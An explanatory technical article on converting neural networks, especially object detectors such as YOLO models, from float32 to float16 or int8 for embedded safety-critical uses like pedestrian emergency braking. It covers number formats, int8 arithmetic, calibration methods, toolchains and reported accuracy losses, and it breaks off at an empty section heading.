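# Post-training quantization of neural networks: accuracy, latency and the choice of precision in safety-critical systems

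## What does lowering a network's numeric precision mean, and why is it done?

A neural network computes with numbers, each stored in a fixed number of bits. Engineers usually train networks in float32, the 32-bit floating-point format. Lowering the precision means storing these numbers, and often doing the arithmetic on them, in a format with fewer bits. The usual choices are float16, a 16-bit floating-point format, and int8, an 8-bit integer format. Post-training quantization means lowering the precision of a trained network without retraining it. Some authors use the term only for conversion to integers, while others also use it for conversion to float16.

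Networks are converted to lower precision mostly because they have to run on small chips in cars, drones or cameras, with little memory, power or time. The converted network takes less space and often runs faster, but rounding slightly changes its numbers and therefore its outputs. Someone has to check the effect of these changes in a system that brakes a car, even though they would hardly matter for a photo album.

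### Weights, activations and multiply-adds

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by numbers of its own, adds up the products and passes the sums on. The layer's own numbers are the weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The numbers that flow between layers are the activations, and the network computes them afresh for each image. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, describe the basic step, which for a single output comes to

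output = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + …

where each *x* is an incoming activation, each *w* a weight, and *b* a fixed offset, the bias. With weights 0.5 and −0.2, activations 2 and 3 and a bias of 0.1, the output is 0.1 + 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.5. A simple function usually follows, for instance one that replaces negative results with zero. One multiplication plus one addition to the running total is a multiply-add, or multiply-accumulate, and these make up most of a network's work.

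A convolutional network, the common type for images, slides the same small block of weights across the whole picture, so it uses each weight many times. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists YOLO26s, a small object detector in the widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, with 9.5 million weights and 20.7 billion arithmetic operations per image. If a multiplication and an addition count as two operations, that is about ten billion multiply-adds, or roughly a thousand for each weight.

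### How float32, float16 and int8 store a number

Floating point works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, a few bits hold an exponent that sets the number's rough size, and the remaining bits hold a fraction that gives its digits. An int8 value is a whole number from −128 to 127, with no exponent.

| | float32 | float16 | int8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| Layout | 1 sign, 8 exponent, 23 fraction | 1 sign, 5 exponent, 10 fraction | signed whole number |
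| Largest value | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 65,504 | 127 steps |
| Gap to the next value above 1 | about 0.00000012 | about 0.00098 | one step, the same everywhere |
| Memory for 10 million weights | 40 MB | 20 MB | 10 MB |

In the two floating-point formats, the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the values. In float16, the gap is about 0.001 between 1 and 2, and 1 between 1,024 and 2,048. A float16 value therefore has about three significant decimal digits at most sizes, compared with about seven for float32. The weakness of float16 is its limited range, since a result well above 65,504 becomes infinity.

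An int8 value needs a scale, the real-number size of one step, to represent a real number. With a scale of 0.01 and integer zero standing for real zero, int8 covers −1.28 to 1.27 in steps of 0.01. Float32 stores a weight of one third as about 0.33333334, float16 as about 0.33325, and int8 with that scale as 0.33. A weight of 2 is outside the int8 range and becomes 1.27. A larger scale would make room for it, but the steps would be coarser for every other number.

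Other short formats include bfloat16, which keeps the 8 exponent bits of float32 but cuts the fraction to 7 bits, and 8-bit floating-point formats. For small devices, Google's developer guide *Post-training quantization* mainly offers int8 and float16.

### What fewer bits save

Lower precision saves memory because each weight takes fewer bytes. Ten million weights take 40 megabytes in float32, at four bytes each, 20 megabytes at two bytes each, and 10 at one byte each. A real int8 file is slightly larger because it also stores the scales, and the biases normally stay at 32 bits. Sapkota and Karkee (2025), in *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, give a range of about 3.0 to 72.3 million weights for the recent YOLO27 detectors, which works out at 12 to 289 megabytes in float32 and 3 to 72 in int8.

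Lower precision reduces the amount of data a chip has to move, as well as the amount it has to store. The chip repeatedly moves weights and activations from memory to the circuits that multiply them, and *Quantized Neural Networks* (2016) notes that a memory access typically uses more energy than the arithmetic itself.

Lower precision also reduces the energy used for arithmetic. *A Construction Kit for Efficient Low Power Neural Network Accelerator Designs* (2021) gives the energy of one multiply-add on an older, 45-nanometre chip process as 4.6 picojoules in float32, 1.5 in float16 and 0.23 in int8. For the ten billion multiply-adds of YOLO26s, that would come to about 48, 16 and 2.4 millijoules per image. The ratio of about twenty to one between float32 and int8 is more useful than the totals, which leave out memory traffic and are based on an old process.

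According to Nagel and colleagues, going from 32 to 8 bits reduces the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16, but this doesn't necessarily make a network 16 times faster. As *Towards Cheaper Inference in Deep Networks with Lower Bit-Width Accumulators* (2024) points out, lower precision lets a chip do more multiplications per second only if its designers built it to support low-precision arithmetic.

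The type of chip therefore matters. An embedded CPU is a small device's general-purpose processor. It can run almost any program and often has other work to do besides running the network. An embedded GPU has many arithmetic units working in parallel, which suits a network's repetitive calculations, and it can often compute directly in float16. An edge accelerator is a chip built specifically to run neural networks on a device. Some, such as Google's Edge TPU, work in integers, so a network must be converted to int8 to run on them.

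### How to measure an object detector

An object detector takes an image and returns boxes, each with a category, such as "person", and a confidence. The confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly the network's output favours that category at that place. The last layers of the network, called the detection head, produce these outputs. The conventional head of YOLO26 produces 8,400 candidate boxes for every image, nearly all of them on empty background.

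The system acts on bounding boxes whose confidence scores are above a threshold and ignores the rest. Engineers choose the threshold, and raising it reduces false detections but makes the system miss more real objects.

A tester checks a detector's box against one that a person or a simulator has marked as correct. The two are compared by intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a pedestrian fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector places a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the minimum IoU is 0.5, the detector's box counts as a true positive. A box that matches no object is a false positive, and an object without a matching box is a false negative.

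Two ratios follow from those counts:

- Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right.
- Recall is the share of the real objects that the detector found.

If there are 100 pedestrians and the detector returns 90 boxes, 81 of them correct, precision is 90% and recall is 81%. Lowering the confidence threshold lets more boxes through, so recall rises or stays the same, and precision usually falls. This is why *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) treats the threshold as something to tune.

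Researchers mostly report a single score, mean average precision (mAP). *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (Terven and Cordova-Esparza, 2023) explains how it is calculated for COCO, a standard set of test images with 80 object categories. For one category, the tester varies the confidence threshold, plots precision against recall and averages the precision at 101 levels of recall. The tester repeats this for ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95, and averages the results across all thresholds and all 80 categories. The score is usually given in points out of 100. The YOLO26 models score between 40.9 and 57.5.

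mAP is convenient for comparing detectors, but a deployed system does not run at an average of thresholds. It runs at one. Nor does it care equally about all 80 categories. Two versions of a network can have the same mAP and still miss different numbers of pedestrians at the setting in use.

One more step often sits between the network and its final answer. Detectors tend to place several boxes on the same object, and non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates:

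1. Discard every box with a confidence below the threshold.
2. Keep the box with the highest confidence among those left.
3. Delete all other boxes whose IoU with it is above a chosen limit.
4. Go back to step 2 until no boxes remain.

The procedure depends on which box has the highest confidence and on whether an overlap is just above or below the limit. A small change in the network's numbers can therefore change which box is kept, though it may also have no effect. Some recent detectors don't need this suppression step. YOLO26 has an alternative head that returns at most 300 boxes without it, and according to Sapkota and Karkee, the larger YOLO27 models work that way by design.

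### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time from an input to its output. Throughput is the number of inputs that the system processes per second. Throughput is the inverse of latency only if the system finishes each input before starting the next.

A GPU that processes eight images together in 80 milliseconds has a throughput of 100 images per second, an average of one every 10 milliseconds, but each image takes at least 80 milliseconds. If the images come from a single camera at ten per second, the first also waits 700 milliseconds for the other seven to arrive, so its answer is ready 780 milliseconds after it was taken. A car at 70 km/h travels 15 metres in that time. Throughput is the right measure for sorting an archive of photographs, but a braking system depends on latency.

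### A pedestrian detector that must also answer in time

A system is safety-critical if its failure or a wrong output can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Whether a system is safety-critical depends on how it is used. The same detector may count visitors in a shop, where an error does little harm, or trigger the brakes of a car.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) works through the second case in detail. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system for country roads. It runs in a simulator, and its makers say nobody should put it in a real vehicle. A radar detects objects on a collision course. When an impact is less than four seconds away, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a YOLO detector, which determines whether the object is a person. If the detector finds a person and the detection passes some further checks, the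 car brakes.

The detector may miss a pedestrian, a hazard that Borg and colleagues rate as very high in severity, although the driver can still brake. It may also mistake an object such as a traffic cone for a pedestrian, making the car brake hard for no reason. They call this ghost braking, which can also be fatal and which the driver has almost no chance to prevent. A very low confidence threshold would detect more pedestrians, but it is not a safe default because it would also cause more false detections.

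Their requirements for the detector include these:

- It misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It produces false positives at a rate of no more than 0.1% per image within 80 metres, or about one in a thousand images.
- It places a pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position.
- It processes at least ten images per second.

The first three are functional requirements, which specify what the output has to be. The last is a timing requirement, which specifies how soon or how often the output has to come. It is stated as a throughput, but for a detector that finishes each image before starting the next, it means an average latency of 100 milliseconds or less. Software engineers often class timing requirements as "non-functional", which is an unfortunate label for a system like this one because a correct answer that comes after the collision is no more useful than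 a wrong one.

At 70 km/h, the highest speed SMIRK is meant for, a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds and about 2 metres in 100 milliseconds. Borg and colleagues judged that reacting faster than 100 milliseconds would make a negligible difference to the total braking distance. Cutting the detector's time from 150 milliseconds to 80 would meet the 100-millisecond requirement, but going from 60 to 30 would add little to safety, though it might free the chip for other work.

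Suppose that the float32 detector finds enough pedestrians but takes 150 milliseconds on the car maker's chosen chip, while an int8 version takes 60. Rounding has also lowered the int8 version's confidence for one distant pedestrian from 0.52 to 0.48, which is below the threshold of 0.50, so the system no longer reacts to that person. The engineers could lower the threshold to 0.45, which would restore the detection but might also make the system mistake a few traffic cones for pedestrians. They could try float16, which rounds far less but may not save enough time, or they could pay for a faster chip. Being faster than required does not compensate for missing a pedestrian, so whichever option they choose, they have to test the version that will run in the car against all of the requirements together.

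## How is a trained network converted to float16 or int8?

Conversion software reads the trained float32 network and writes a float16 or int8 version of it. Three programs are common. LiteRT, formerly TensorFlow Lite, is Google's software for running networks on phones and other small devices. ONNX Runtime runs networks saved in ONNX, a file format that most training software can export. TensorRT is NVIDIA's software for running networks on its GPUs.

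Converting to float16 mostly means rounding each number to the nearest float16 value. Converting to int8 takes more work because it requires choosing which range of real numbers the 256 integers will cover.

### Float16: rounding, overflow and vanishing numbers

Float16 keeps 11 significant binary digits, so rounding normally changes a number by at most one part in 2,048, or about 0.05%. That is harmless for most weights and activations, but it can matter for pixel coordinates. Between 512 and 1,024, neighbouring float16 values are 0.5 apart, so a box edge at 640.3 pixels becomes 640.5. The error of at most a quarter of a pixel hardly matters for a pedestrian 40 pixels wide, but it is 4% of the width of a distant one who fills only 6 pixels. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, float16 coordinates above 1,024 are a whole pixel apart, so the error can reach half a pixel. Many detectors first compute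 a box's small offset from a nearby grid point, and float16 stores that offset accurately. These larger errors arise only if the detector also adds the grid point's position in float16.

Large sums can overflow in float16. A layer that adds up 2,000 products averaging 40 reaches 80,000, which is above the float16 limit of 65,504 and becomes infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity, or multiplying it by zero, then gives "not a number" (NaN), and so does almost any later calculation that uses this value. Testing whether NaN is above or below a threshold always returns "false", so a box whose confidence is NaN either always passes the confidence test or never does, depending on how the programmer wrote the test. Some chips add up the products in float32, which avoids overflow in the sum, but the result still has to fit into float16 if the layer passes it on in that format.

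Float16 starts to lose precision below about 0.00006 and rounds anything below about 0.00000003 to zero. Programmers often add a tiny constant such as 0.00000001 to a denominator so that the network never divides by zero. In float16 that constant becomes zero and no longer prevents the division. The converter described in ONNX Runtime's *Create Float16 and Mixed Precision Models* avoids this by raising positive constants below 0.0000001 to that value. By default it also lowers constants above 10,000 to 10,000, even though float16 can hold values up to 65,504, so an engineer should check whether the network contains any.

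If converting every operation gives poor results, the engineer can leave some in float32, which makes a mixed-precision network. ONNX Runtime has a tool that searches for these operations automatically. It converts a group of operations to float16 and compares the network's outputs with those of the original. If they differ too much, it splits the group in half and tries each half separately.

NVIDIA's *AutoCast (ONNX)* describes a simpler rule. By default, an operation stays in float32 if its inputs or outputs exceed 512 in magnitude, because float16 is too coarse for values that large. The tool measures these values by running the network on sample inputs, or on random numbers if the engineer supplies none. Supplying real road images is safer, because random numbers may produce smaller activations.

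A network stored in float16 may still run in float32. According to Google, LiteRT by default converts float16 weights back to float32 when the network runs on a CPU, while its GPU software can calculate in float16 directly. On the CPU, only the weights are rounded to float16, not the activations. A test on a desktop CPU would therefore miss any overflow that happens on the GPU in the car.

### The int8 formulas, with an example

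The usual method comes from Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, who developed it at Google for phone processors. Two numbers connect the integers to the real numbers: the scale *s*, or step size, and the zero-point *z*, the integer that stands for real zero. To quantize a real number *x*, divide it by the scale, round, add the zero-point, and cut off anything outside the int8 range:

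*q* = clamp(round(*x* / *s*) + *z*, −128, 127)

To dequantize, meaning to get an approximate real number back:

*x̂* = *s* × (*q* − *z*)

Asymmetric quantization fits the integers to the smallest and largest value to be covered:

*s* = (max − min) / 255 and *z* = −128 − round(min / *s*)

Symmetric quantization sets the zero-point to 0 and covers the same distance on both sides of zero:

*s* = (largest absolute value) / 127

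Papers define "scale" differently. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (Wu, Judd and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the number of steps per unit, which is the reciprocal of the scale used here, so its formulas multiply by the scale where the formulas here divide by it.

The real number zero must map exactly to an integer. Convolutional layers fill the border around an image with zeros, and the common ReLU function replaces every negative number with zero, so a small error in representing zero would recur thousands of times in every layer.

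For example, the activations −0.5, 0.033, 0.284, 1.278 and 2.05 span a range of 2.55, so the scale is 2.55 / 255 = 0.01 and the zero-point is −128 + 50 = −78. The activation 0.284 becomes round(28.4) − 78 = −50, which represents 0.01 × (−50 + 78) = 0.28.

A sixth activation of 20.5, ten times the largest of the others, would widen the range to 21, increase the scale to about 0.082 and move the zero-point to −122.

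| Activation | int8, without the outlier | Value it stands for | int8, with the outlier | Value it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −128 | −0.50 | −128 | −0.494 |
| 0.033 | −75 | 0.03 | −122 | 0 |
| 0.284 | −50 | 0.28 | −119 | 0.247 |
| 1.278 | 50 | 1.28 | −106 | 1.318 |
| 2.05 | 127 | 2.05 | −97 | 2.059 |
| 20.5 | – | – | 127 | 20.506 |

The original five activations now share 32 of the 256 integers, and the smallest positive one has become zero. This happened because the array now also contains a large number; the five activations had the same values before quantization as they did without it.

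Symmetric quantization would give a step of 0.016 without the outlier and 0.16 with it. It is coarser here because it assigns as many integers to negative numbers as to positive ones, and these activations are mostly positive. A ReLU outputs no negative numbers, so symmetric int8 leaves half of its integers unused after one.

### Rounding error and clipping error

The other way to deal with the outlier is to keep the range at −0.5 to 2.05 and reduce 20.5 to 2.05. The five ordinary activations then keep their small quantization step, but the outlier is wrong by 18.45. Nagel and colleagues describe this choice as a trade-off between two kinds of error.

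Rounding error affects every number inside the range and is at most half the step *s*. If the errors are spread evenly between −*s*/2 and *s*/2, their variance, which is the average squared error, is *s*²/12. The typical (root-mean-square) error is about 0.003 for a step of 0.01 and about 0.024 for a step of 0.082, and the variance is about 68 times as large for the larger step.

Clipping affects only numbers outside the range, but the error it causes has no upper limit. When a layer adds up hundreds of products, many of the rounding errors cancel out because some are positive and others negative. Clipping errors at the top of the range do not cancel in this way, because clipping a positive number always makes it smaller. Nagel and colleagues name clipping as the main cause of shifts in a layer's average output.

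In the example, clipping the outlier adds a squared error of about 340, while the wider range adds about 0.00056 for each ordinary activation. Of these two ranges, the clipped one has the lower total squared error only if such an outlier appears less than about once in 600,000 activations. Squared error is a rough guide to whether the network still detects the pedestrian, which depends on how later layers use the outlier and the small activations.

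### How a layer calculates with integers

To save arithmetic as well as memory, the chip has to multiply the integers directly, without turning them back into real numbers first. The method of Jacob and colleagues does this as follows, with *w* for weights, *x* for incoming activations and *y* for outputs:

*q*ᵧ = *z*ᵧ + *M* × (bias + Σ (*q*_w − *z*_w)(*q*ₓ − *z*ₓ)), where *M* = *s*_w × *s*ₓ / *s*ᵧ

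The quantized layer also rounds each output and clamps it to the int8 range. The layer from the previous section, with weights 0.5 and −0.2, activations 2 and 3 and a bias of 0.1, gives 0.5 in real numbers. Suppose the weights have a scale of 0.004 and a zero-point of 0, the incoming activations have a scale of 0.02 and a zero-point of −128, and the outputs have a scale of 0.01 and a zero-point of −128.

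1. The weights become 125 and −50. The activations become −28 and 22, or 100 and 150 after subtracting the zero-point.
2. The chip multiplies and adds: 125 × 100 − 50 × 150 = 5,000. One unit of this sum stands for 0.004 × 0.02 = 0.00008.
3. The converter has already stored the bias in the same unit, as 0.1 / 0.00008 = 1,250. The total is 6,250.
4. The chip multiplies the total by *M* = 0.00008 / 0.01 = 0.008, which gives 50, and adds the output zero-point. The result is −78.

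The integer −78 represents the real number 0.01 × (−78 + 128) = 0.5. This example uses scales chosen to make every step exact, whereas a real layer rounds in steps 1, 3 and 4.

The product of two int8 numbers can reach 16,384, so the chip normally adds these products in a 32-bit integer, which has room for about 131,000 products of that size. Biases stay at 32 bits because, as Jacob and colleagues point out, an error in a bias adds the same error to every output that uses it.

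The multiplier *M* is not a whole number, so a chip without floating-point circuits cannot use it directly. Jacob and colleagues found that *M* was always between 0 and 1 in practice, and they write it as a number between 0.5 and 1 divided by a power of two. In the example, 0.008 is 0.512 / 2⁶. The chip multiplies by a 32-bit integer that represents 0.512 and then shifts the result six binary places to the right, which divides it by 64.

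Jacob and colleagues report that always rounding halves upwards pushes a network's outputs up and can noticeably reduce its accuracy. One instruction on Arm processors rounds this way, turning −1.5 into −1 rather than the −2 they wanted. According to NVIDIA's *Quantization Workflows*, TensorRT rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2 and 3.5 becomes 4.

Zero-points require some extra arithmetic. If only the activations have one, the correction depends on the weights alone, so the converter can calculate it once and add it to the bias. If the weights have one too, the chip must also sum the incoming activations for every input. Jacob and colleagues consider this a small overhead for large matrices, since multiplying two *N* × *N* matrices takes about 2*N*³ operations and the corrections only 2*N*². Wu and colleagues warn that it can cancel the speed advantage of integers.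 Layer size explains part of the difference. Some layers in small networks use only nine weights per output, so nine extra additions are a large share of the work. Most converters now avoid the extra sum by using symmetric weights.

Before adding two arrays with different scales, the chip has to rescale one. Detectors also often join two arrays into one, which requires either a shared scale or another rounding step. Curved functions such as SiLU, which many YOLO detectors use in place of ReLU, can lose accuracy with an int8 input. NVIDIA's *Explicit Quantization* therefore recommends keeping the preceding layer's output in higher precision.

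The processor can also change the result. ONNX Runtime's *Quantize ONNX Models* warns of an instruction on some x86 CPUs that stores intermediate sums in 16 bits when activations are unsigned and weights are signed. Two products of 255 × 127 add up to 64,770, above the 16-bit limit of 32,767, so the CPU caps the sum at that limit. Newer CPUs with a dedicated int8 instruction do not have this problem. Engineers can avoid it on older CPUs by limiting the weights to 7 bits, but if they test on a new CPU and deploy on an old one, the same file may produce different detections.

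### One scale for an array, or one for each channel

The simplest choice is per-tensor quantization, which uses a single scale for the whole tensor (array) of weights in a layer. Jacob and colleagues used it throughout. Each block of weights that slides across the image produces a set of results called an output channel. Per-tensor quantization works badly when the weights for different output channels differ greatly in size.

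Suppose the weights of one channel reach 1.27 and those of another only 0.0127. A shared scale of 0.01 suits the first channel but rounds every weight in the second to −0.01, 0 or 0.01. Per-channel quantization gives the second channel its own scale of 0.0001, so a weight of 0.004 is stored as the integer 40 instead of 0.

Giving each output channel's weights their own scale adds little computation. All the products in one output's sum use weights from the same channel, so the chip can add up the integers first and apply the scale at the end. Each sum also mixes activations from many input channels, so if each input channel had its own activation scale, the chip would have to rescale inside the sum. Int8 networks therefore usually have per-channel weight scales and per-tensor activation scales, the combination NVIDIA recommends. Nagel and colleagues advise checking the chip first, because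 not all commercial hardware supports per-channel weights.

Batch normalization makes the choice more important. Many networks have this operation after a convolution to keep activations at a convenient size during training. For each channel, it subtracts a mean *μ*, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned number *γ* and adds another, *β*. After training, all four stay the same, so the converter can merge them into the weights and bias of the convolution:

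new *w* = *γw* / √(*σ*² + *ε*)

new *b* = *β* + *γ*(*b* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + *ε*)

where *σ*² is the variance and *ε* a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is called folding. In real-number arithmetic it leaves the output unchanged and removes an operation. But it also multiplies each channel's weights by a different factor. If the factor is 0.1 for one channel and 5 for another, weights that used to be the same size now differ 50-fold.

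Wu and colleagues measured the effect of folding on EfficientNet b0, a small image classifier, with only the weights in int8. With a single scale per layer, folding reduced accuracy from 76.7% to 12.9%. With per-channel scales, accuracy was 76.7% with or without folding. The converter has to fold before it sets the scales, since folding changes the weights they must cover. ONNX Runtime's documentation recommends folding in a separate preparation step, so that engineers looking for errors can still match the network's layers before and after quantization.

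### Calibration: choosing the range of the activations

The converter can read the range of the weights from the model file. Activations depend on the input, so the converter has to run sample images through the network and record each layer's output. This step, called calibration, needs no labels. For LiteRT, Google suggests about 100 to 500 samples from the training or validation data.

Minimum-maximum calibration sets the range from the smallest and largest activations in the samples. It clips none of the sampled activations, but a single outlier can make the step much larger, as in the table above.

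Percentile calibration ignores a fixed share of the largest activations. At the 99.99th percentile, it clips one activation in 10,000. A layer with 64 channels of 160 × 160 positions has about 1.6 million activations, so about 160 would be clipped in an average image.

Entropy calibration compares histograms, which show what share of the activations falls into each narrow band of values. The software tries many cut-off points. For each one, it works out how the histogram would look after clipping and rounding to int8, and measures the difference from the original histogram with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

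*D* = Σ *p* × ln(*p* / *p′*)

where *p* is a band's original share and *p′* its share after quantization. The software keeps the cut-off with the smallest *D*. Suppose four neighbouring bands hold 40%, 10%, 30% and 20% of the activations, and int8 is too coarse to separate the first from the second or the third from the fourth. The best reconstruction is then 25% in each band, and *D* is about 0.11. If the original shares had been equal within each pair, *D* would be zero, because merging the bands would have lost nothing.

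Nagel and colleagues also describe choosing the range with the smallest mean squared error, which punishes large clipping errors more directly.

Wu and colleagues compared minimum-maximum calibration, entropy calibration and several percentiles on 19 networks, simulating the int8 rounding in ordinary training software. No method was best for all of them. RetinaNet, an object detector, had an mAP of 39.3 in float32, 38.9 with minimum-maximum calibration and 39.2 with the 99.999th percentile, but only 35.3 with the 99.9th, which clipped too much. For Inception v4, an image classifier, minimum-maximum calibration reduced accuracy from 79.7% to 0.1%, while entropy calibration kept it at 79.6%. They suspect that outliers caused the drop. For weights with per-channel scales, the plain maximum was good enough in every network they tried.

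Wu and colleagues recommend trying several methods and comparing the accuracy of the results, because each additional method takes little effort. The comparison should use different images from those used for calibration.

All of these methods compare numbers within one layer, without checking whether the detector still finds the same objects. They also cover only what was in the samples. Suppose the sample images all show dry roads by day, and an activation never exceeds 5. If headlights at night push that activation to 8, the int8 network reduces it to 5. Samples for a braking system should therefore include the conditions it will meet, such as darkness and rain. Google's guide also shows how to calibrate with random numbers, but only to test that the conversion runs. Anyone who copies that code has to replace the random numbers before using the network for anything else.

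### Static, dynamic and weight-only conversion

Static quantization stores the activation ranges from calibration with the network and uses them for every input. If these are minimum-maximum ranges, one outlier in the calibration samples makes the quantization step larger for every input. Dynamic quantization calculates the range of each array of activations while the network is running, so an outlier makes the step larger only for the input in which it occurs.

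Dynamic quantization needs no calibration and is usually more accurate than static quantization, but finding the range takes time on every run. ONNX Runtime recommends static quantization for convolutional networks, which include most object detectors on small devices, and dynamic quantization for transformers. In LiteRT's dynamic mode, layers calculate in int8 but store their outputs in floating point, so it does not suit chips that can only handle integers. For Google's Edge TPU, the engineer has to choose full integer quantization and require an int8 version of every operation. Otherwise, LiteRT may leave some operations in float32, even if the network is described as int8.

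Weight-only conversion stores the weights in a format with fewer bits but converts them back to floating point before multiplying. It reduces storage and memory traffic, but not the amount of arithmetic. This helps large language models, which may read billions of weights to produce a single word. A convolutional detector gains less speed because it reuses each weight many times, though its file still shrinks. TensorRT offers weight-only conversion only for 4-bit integers in matrix multiplications.

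The three programs currently handle these choices as follows. The entries for TensorRT also draw on NVIDIA's *Quantization Schemes*.

| | LiteRT | ONNX Runtime | TensorRT 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| int8 weights | symmetric, per-tensor or per-channel | per-channel as an option | symmetric, per-tensor or per-channel |
| int8 activations | asymmetric, per-tensor | symmetric or asymmetric | symmetric, per-tensor |
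| Static ranges | from sample inputs | minimum-maximum, entropy or percentile | calculated before TensorRT reads the network |
| Dynamic int8 activations | yes, on CPUs | yes | no |

After a ReLU, LiteRT can spread all 256 int8 values over the positive activations, while TensorRT can use only the 128 from 0 to 127. The same detector can therefore give slightly different int8 results in LiteRT and TensorRT, even with identical calibration images.

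In TensorRT 10, an engineer could set an option for float16 or int8, and the software chose which layers to run in lower precision. NVIDIA's *Migrating from TensorRT 10.x to 11.x* explains that version 11 removed these options because this automatic choice could harm accuracy and gave engineers too little control. The network must now contain "quantize" and "dequantize" steps, which mark where numbers change format, so many older tutorials no longer work. TensorRT merges these steps with the neighbouring layers into integer operations. NVIDIA (2026) released TensorRT 11.0.1 for its DriveOS vehicle software in July.

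The change is useful for a safety-critical system because a reviewer can read from the file which layers use int8. It does not guarantee identical outputs, because TensorRT may still reorder floating-point calculations. For example, it may replace *a* × *s* + *b* × *s* with (*a* + *b*) × *s*, and the two results can differ in the last digit.

### Training with the rounding included

The alternative to converting a finished network is quantization-aware training. During training, the software quantizes and immediately dequantizes the weights and activations, so the network calculates with the same rounding errors it will have later. It keeps the underlying weights in float32, because many training steps change a weight by less than one int8 step. Training adjusts each weight according to how the output responds to a small change in it, but a rounded number either does not respond or jumps.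 The usual solution, the straight-through estimator, ignores the rounding when calculating this response, as long as the number is inside the quantization range. Wu and colleagues recommend starting from the best calibrated int8 network and training for about 10% of the original time, with an initial learning rate of 1% of the original one. Quantization-aware training often recovers accuracy that post-training quantization loses, but it requires the training data, the training software and more computing time, and engineers have to test the network again with its new weights. Jacob and colleagues trained their int8 object detectors in this way, so their detection scores do not show how well post-training quantization works.

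## How much accuracy is lost on standard tests?

Object detectors lose almost no accuracy on standard test images when converted to float16. They lose more when converted to int8. Without retraining, most compact int8 detectors in recent studies lost between one and eight points of mAP. A few lost less than half a point, and one, in *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026), returned no detections.

### Float16

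Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, tested five sizes of the YOLO12 detector on COCO images. Converting them from float32 to float16 changed mAP by at most 0.04 points, and one size's score did not change.

The result was similar for YOLO26s trained to detect fruit. Dimitrovski, Spasev and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture*, trained one detector each for mangoes, blueberries, strawberries and apples, and ran them on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and cameras. In TensorRT, float16 scored between 0.12 points lower and 0.06 points higher than float32. When they trained each detector five times from different random seeds, the standard deviation of its scores was 0.17 to 1.84 points, depending on the fruit. Retraining the same network therefore changes its score more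 than converting it to float16 does.

Image classifiers, which assign one category to a whole image, behave the same way. In *Hardware optimization on Android for inference of AI models*, Gherasim and García Sánchez (2025) measured 79.06% accuracy for the classifier ResNet-50 on a tablet's GPU in both float32 and float16. A satellite-image encoder in *Quantized Edge Inference of a Self-Supervised SAR-Optical Encoder on Commodity x86 Hardware* (2026) also scored the same in both formats.

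An equal mAP can still hide changes in which pedestrians a detector finds.

### Int8 on five sizes of YOLO12

Karimov and colleagues ran their tests on an RTX 2070, a desktop graphics card, one image at a time. TensorRT ran the float32, float16 and static int8 versions, and ONNX Runtime ran a dynamic 8-bit version. They calibrated the static int8 version on 1,000 images from COCO's training set. They measured accuracy on the 5,000 separate images in COCO's validation set.

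| YOLO12 size | mAP float32 | mAP float16 | mAP static int8 | int8 loss, points | int8 loss, relative | Latency float32 / float16 / int8 (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 40.5 | 40.4 | 33.3 | 7.2 | 18% | 3.8 / 2.2 / 2.6 |
| Small | 47.6 | 47.6 | 41.1 | 6.5 | 14% | 8.6 / 3.5 / 4.0 |
| Medium | 52.3 | 52.2 | 48.5 | 3.7 | 7% | 20.5 / 6.3 / 6.9 |
| Large | 53.5 | 53.5 | 50.8 | 2.7 | 5% | 30.3 / 10.2 / 11.5 |
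| Extra-large | 55.1 | 55.1 | 52.0 | 3.1 | 6% | 61.3 / 18.2 / 18.4 |

The smallest model lost the most, but size does not always predict the loss. Gherasim and García Sánchez measured int8 losses of 6.1 to 7.5 points across five sizes of YOLOv8, and the second-largest lost the most.

Int8 quantization also lowered mAP@0.5, which uses a single IoU threshold of 0.5, by 2.5 to 9.0 points. Moving the boxes by a pixel or two would rarely affect this score, so the int8 networks must have placed some boxes far off or ranked more real objects below false detections.

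In measurements by Karimov and colleagues, float16 was more accurate than int8 and 0.2 to 1.3 milliseconds faster at every model size. This contradicts their statement that static int8 gave the greatest reductions in latency. The medium model in float16 scored slightly higher than the extra-large model in int8, 52.2 against 52.0, in about a third of the time. An engineer with this graphics card would have no reason to choose int8 for speed or accuracy, but one whose chip works only in integers could not use float16.

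The dynamic 8-bit scores also look odd, because they equal the float32 scores to four decimal places (on a scale from 0 to 1) for all five sizes, in both mAP and mAP@0.5. The losses under noise and blur are identical too. Float16 rounds much more finely than 8 bits, and it still changed nine of the same ten scores, so 8-bit weights should have changed at least some of them. Perhaps the test loaded the float32 file by mistake, or the converter left most layers in float32. The dynamic version was slower, at 6.5 milliseconds for the nano model and 67.5 for the extra-large one, but this doesn't settle the question, because Karimov and colleagues give no float32 latency for ONNX Runtime for comparison.

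Gherasim and García Sánchez found that dynamic quantization lowered YOLOv8's accuracy by at most 0.1 points. This result is better evidence of the quantized model's accuracy than an exact tie would be.

### Noise, blur and calibration on degraded images

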